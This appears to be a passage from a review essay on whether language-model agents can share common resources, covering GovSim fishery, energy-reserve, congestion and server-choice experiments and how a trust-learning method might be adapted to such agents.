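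| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **o3** | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The equals did well partly because the payoffs favoured restraint. Each agent earned a point for every $3 it took, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool, so taking an extra $3 gained it only 0.25 points. If the pool had only just been refilling, it would start the next round $6 smaller, and the agent would lose 1.5 points if everyone took as much as before. In GovSim's lake, by contrast, an agent that took an extra ton still gained overall.

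Groups of equals do worse when agents can starve. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran GovSim's fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. The lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed only 35, but all five agents survived the full game in only 52.5% of 40 runs. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank until it could supply only 32.5 units a round, all five survived in 5% of runs.

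Agents sharing an energy reserve show a similar pattern. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity from a shared, self-replenishing reserve. The agents were copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 and could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve as long as demand didn't exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, within five to seven rounds they drew the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest.

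The agents in that study had a selfish reason to hold back. The researchers calculated that, at δ = 0.95, agents that each cared only about their own electricity supply would preserve the reserve. The language models seemed to behave more like agents with a lower δ. A tragedy of the commons can therefore happen even when restraint is in each agent's own interest, if the agents don't plan far enough ahead.

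Welfare can also fall as groups grow. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as code, with either selfish or public-spirited instructions. Simulated users then copied the combinations of model and instruction that earned the most. In the common-pool game, welfare settled at 91% of the possible range in groups of 4 and at 15% in groups of 64. The agents saw only how many others had held back in the previous round, not who they were. ETL is meant for anonymous groups like these, but Chen and colleagues tested it on no more than four agents in the Tower.

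### When too many agents try at once

The effects of overusing a lake build up over several rounds, while other resources, such as a wireless channel or a row of charging points, can be full one moment and free the next. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a resource of this second kind. In each round, seven agents separately decided whether to use it or hold back. They did not know its capacity, which ranged from one to six users, or how many other agents there were.

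The agents ran on very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which could fit on a device. They made each decision as follows:

1. The model read how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, for example "3,1,2,4,", and gave a probability for each possible next number.
2. A program added up the probabilities of the numbers that would fit within the capacity. The result, F, was the model's forecast that there would be room.
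3. The agent tried to use the resource with probability p × F + (1 − p) × (1 − F), where p was its disposition.

An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, while one with p = 0 does the opposite. If F is 0.2, the first tries 20% of the time and the second 80%.

If the resource had room for every agent that tried to use it, the agents that tried gained 1 point and those that held back lost 1. If too many tried, the scores reversed.

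Johnson compared five populations. The simplest had seven identical agents that tried at random. The other four had identical agents that learned by adjusting p, different models that didn't learn, different models that did, and different models that both learned and formed groups. A separate mechanism let agents form groups with others of a similar disposition.

When the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least. Mixing different models increased overload, and adding learning increased it further. Forming groups reduced it, by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for two agents. When there was room for more than about half of the agents, the order reversed. The mixed learners almost never overloaded the resource, and forming groups made the result slightly worse.

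Johnson attributes the effect of groups to their size. The agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Members of a group tend to act alike, so the variation in demand grows roughly with the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven move together. Smaller groups produce fewer extreme peaks in demand, which helps when capacity is low, but they also keep demand from rising to use the capacity when it is plentiful.

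The comparison with the simplest population is less informative than it looks, because Johnson gave that population the answer. Its agents tried with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, although the other agents had to manage without being told either number. The next table compares this rule with seven agents that each toss a fair coin. It shows how often too many would try, calculated from the probabilities:

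| Room for | Probability set from the capacity | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 26% | 94% |
| 2 agents | 32% | 77% |
| 3 agents | 35% | 50% |
| 4 agents | 36% | 23% |
| 5 agents | 36% | 6% |
| 6 agents | 34% | 1% |

The coin-tossers also do worse under scarcity and better under abundance, and the two rules' results cross at the same point as those of Johnson's populations. With room for only one agent, the population with groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the coin-tossers' 94%. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the simplest agents knowing the capacity, rather than from diversity or learning. The effect of groups is better supported, because Johnson compared otherwise identical populations with and without groups and found the same reversal with 15 agents.

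The effect of using different models also depends on which agents are compared. When resources were scarce, learning agents that all used the same model did worst, so mixing models reduced overload among agents that learned.

A population can also score well on overload while leaving part of the resource unused. In the population with groups, only three or four agents tried to use the resource in an average round, however much room there was. When there was room for six, two or three places stayed empty.

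### Capacity that nobody uses

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied idle capacity. Sixteen agents each had one computing job to finish within four rounds, on either of two servers. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six jobs a round. Server B could process two jobs in every round. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as down after A had recovered.

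The agents first had to discover that server A had recovered. In one test, the researchers sent every job to B for two rounds, then let the 12 agents still waiting choose freely. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the existing rules, neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A could recover and would stay up if it did. With this explanation and a report that gave each server its own timestamp, Luna chose A 58% of the time and Haiku 99%. With the explanation and a more compact report, both models almost never chose A.

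Sharing the news could instead send too many agents to A. In another test, nine jobs remained for the final round and the agents saw a record of a successful request at A. When also told that A would stay up, all nine Haiku agents chose A in every run. A processed six jobs and B processed none, although together they could have handled eight. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have had a two-in-three chance of success there and certain success at B. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, left some capacity unused after the news was shared.

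The agents failed because they received the same information and reacted in the same way. If each had picked B at random 28% of the time, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average instead of six. The researchers tried something similar by adding a number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs when the numbers within a group were different than when they were identical. They chose each server about as often as before, but no longer all chose the same one at the same time.

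Johnson's agents could overload a resource by trying too often, while Ezaki and colleagues' agents wasted one by staying away or crowding into the same place. A rule that makes agents take less would help with the first problem and worsen the second. ETL could have trouble with both parts of the server task. A trusting agent explores less, so it would lose some of the randomness that spreads agents out. A long outage could also lower its trust, even though no other agent had done anything wrong.

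### Relations, norms and rules

Researchers have tried several ways of getting language-model agents to share. The simplest is to describe their relationships in the prompt. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements to GovSim prompts about the agents' attitude to each other, their trust in what the others say, or their influence on each other. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B in groups of three and five.

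Positive relations generally led to more sustainable fishing than negative ones. In groups of three, the difference was clear in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation. But telling agents their relations were positive didn't reliably work better than not mentioning relations. In groups of five, it often helped Llama a lot, barely affected GPT-4.1, and sometimes made the other two models do worse. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral changed the results.

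These statements never changed during a game, so an agent still read that it trusted a neighbour even after that neighbour had emptied the lake. ETL's trust state, by contrast, depends on what has happened. The study is still relevant because it shows that the word "trust" in a prompt can change behaviour even when it gives no information about how anyone has acted.

Agents can also learn from each other. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) didn't tell agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents could see how well others were doing, punish them at a cost to themselves, and vote on a shared norm for harvesting. The researchers then stopped agents from seeing others' results, voting, or both. Groups that could vote but not see others' results lasted 27.1 rounds on average, and groups that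 could see results but not vote lasted 17.6. Groups that could do neither lasted the shortest, at 16.2 rounds.

Agents in the last condition had only their own history and what they saw of the environment, which is roughly the information that ETL uses. The result suggests that language models need help to learn restraint from their own outcomes, but it doesn't show that ETL would fail, because these agents had no trust state. Copying others could mislead selfish groups, since an agent emptying the lake can look successful for a while.

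Elected leaders can also help agents cooperate. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents in a version of GovSim voted for a leader and a harvesting plan in each round. Survival time rose by 128.6% and social welfare by 55.4%. The fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 in each round, so some groups faced shortages that no agent had caused.

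Rehm went further and let agents write their own laws as short programs. The agents tested each proposal on a copy of the game and then voted on it. Laws could limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. In the fishery with enough for everyone, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75.0%. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Taken alone, a difference this large would arise by chance 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%.

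The advantage of self-made laws disappeared when the lake could no longer feed everyone. Its sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four of the five agents, and only one run in 40 succeeded with self-made laws, compared with none without them. Equal restraint would have left all five agents short, with 5.6 units each when they needed 7. To avoid starvation, the group had to rely on savings or expel someone, which Rehm's measure still counts as success.

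Agents often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Letting the models reason longer raised the success rate under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had expelled members. Starting with 100 units in a shared treasury also raised the rate to 27.5%, but 10 of the 11 groups that succeeded this way kept all five members. Trust can't replace missing food, though it might affect whether agents agree to share what they have saved.

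### Agents with an explicit trust score

Some studies measure trust without giving agents a score to act on. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) estimates trust afterwards from the agents' moves. In one example, two agents acting as competing sellers gradually cut their output, and the trust value that best fits their choices rises from 0 to 1 over five rounds. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how much agents trusted each other in six repeated games, including a tragedy of the commons. Neither result shows whether giving agents a trust score would change what they do.

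The closest test comes from negotiation. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents bargain over a series of 20 projects. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, and a deal needed the support of four. After each negotiation, the agents gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. In two of the three methods tested, the update was

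new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × latest rating

The prompt for the next negotiation included the scores. Some agents received only the scores and a definition of trust, while others also received guidance on how to use them. The researchers also ran controls with guidance but uninformative scores. These are the results for Grok 4.1 Fast in the setting where it gained most, with the agents choosing their own criteria for trust:

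| What the agents received | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| **No trust scores** | 45.5% |
| **Updated scores, no guidance** | 45.0% |
| **Guidance, every score fixed at 0.5** | 49.0% |
| **Guidance, random scores** | 55.5% |
| **Guidance, updated scores** | 68.5% |

The agents usually identified the saboteur within five negotiations, but this didn't help them until the prompt explained how to use the information. Guidance without informative scores helped less, and neither control clearly differed from having no scores. The benefit also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did but gained at most 16 percentage points, with no clear gain in the other setting.

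Each agent in this experiment had a separate score for every partner, whereas ETL's experiments used no identities. The agents were also trying to reach an agreement, while those in ETL's experiments had to resist the temptation to take more. The results show that a trust score can influence a language model, but not that a single score based on an agent's own outcomes would protect a shared resource.

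### What ETL would need

No published study appears to have tested ETL on language-model agents, so how to apply it to them is a design question that other studies only partly answer.

#### Where the two signals come from

ETL needs a support signal s and a dissatisfaction signal d. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a resource remains nearby, whether payoffs are above a safe level, or whether the agent has been harmed. In GovSim, an agent that tracked only its own catch would notice the decline too late. In the fishery example, agents that each asked for 12 tons got their full catch until the month they emptied the lake, although the stock had been falling all along. A designer would have to base at least one signal on the stock.

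A program could calculate the signals, or the model could judge them from what it reads. Letting the model judge is more flexible, but GovSim agents can talk, so a greedy agent could persuade the others that nothing is wrong. In the negotiation study, agents that reported only good and bad events and left the calculation to a standard formula did about as well as agents that set the scores themselves. A program could calculate ETL's update in the same way.

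#### Where trust acts

The designer also has to choose how the trust state affects behaviour. There are at least three options:

- **In the prompt.** The agent could read "your trust is 0.3" before it chooses a catch. Sarker and colleagues' results suggest that it would also need guidance. But an instruction to take less when trust is high comes close to telling the agent to cooperate, so any cooperation would no longer emerge from trust alone.
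- **In the sampling.** Trust could change the model's temperature, which sets how randomly it picks each word. But a higher temperature may only change how the agent explains its choice of 10 tons, not the choice itself.
- **In a separate controller.** The model could propose a catch, and a program could then change it according to trust. Johnson's agents worked somewhat like this, since a program combined each model's forecast with a disposition that could change. A controller gives the designer the most reliable control, but the designer then has to write the cooperative choice into it, as Chen seems to have done for the Tower.

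ETL leaves an agent's reward selfish. A language-model agent with fixed weights has no reward to learn from during the game, only a goal in its prompt, so the equivalent is to leave that goal unchanged. Changing the goal can greatly affect how agents behave. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) asked some agents to maximise their own energy and others to maximise the group's. The agents asked to maximise the group's energy began donating energy to revive agents that had run out, sometimes sacrificing their own survival.

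#### What replaces the exploration rate

A language model has no table of estimates to update, so it can learn from a random action only if the result appears in a later prompt. Hansen and colleagues found that a memory of earlier rounds helped agents judge which risks were worth taking.

Random actions are also dangerous in a shared lake. If four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and the fifth picks a number between 0 and 100 at random, the fifth agent has a more than 40% chance of ending the game at once. If all five agents explored like this 10% of the time, fewer than one game in ten would last 12 months. A safer way to explore might be to change the catch by a ton or two, or to ask the model to propose a cautious alternative.

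ETL's exploration rate would also change too slowly for so short a game. Starting at 0.1, it would fall only to 0.094 after 12 steps of steady trust, or rise to 0.31 after 12 steps of fluctuating trust. ETL agents in the Tower had thousands of episodes to adapt.

ETL's rule for choosing an action also needs clarification. In Chen and colleagues' equation, an agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε if its trust is above 0.5 and its situation is stable, and with probability ε otherwise. Taken literally, at ε = 0.1 a trusting agent in a stable situation follows its preference 90% of the time and a distrustful one only 10%. Lowering ε would then make the first agent more predictable and the second more erratic. A designer would have to decide whether distrust should lead a language model to experiment, protect itself or take less.

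#### A first test

GovSim would be a good place to start, because Bharadwaj and colleagues have already run Q-learners on its lake. A researcher could give the same language model no trust score, a score fixed at a neutral value, a random score or ETL's updated score, with the same guidance whenever it has a score. Making the stock sometimes fall by chance would show whether agents blame each other for bad luck. Letting capacity recover after a shortage would show whether they start using it again. The researcher should record unused capacity as well as survival, because a group that takes almost nothing can keep a lake full without benefiting from it.
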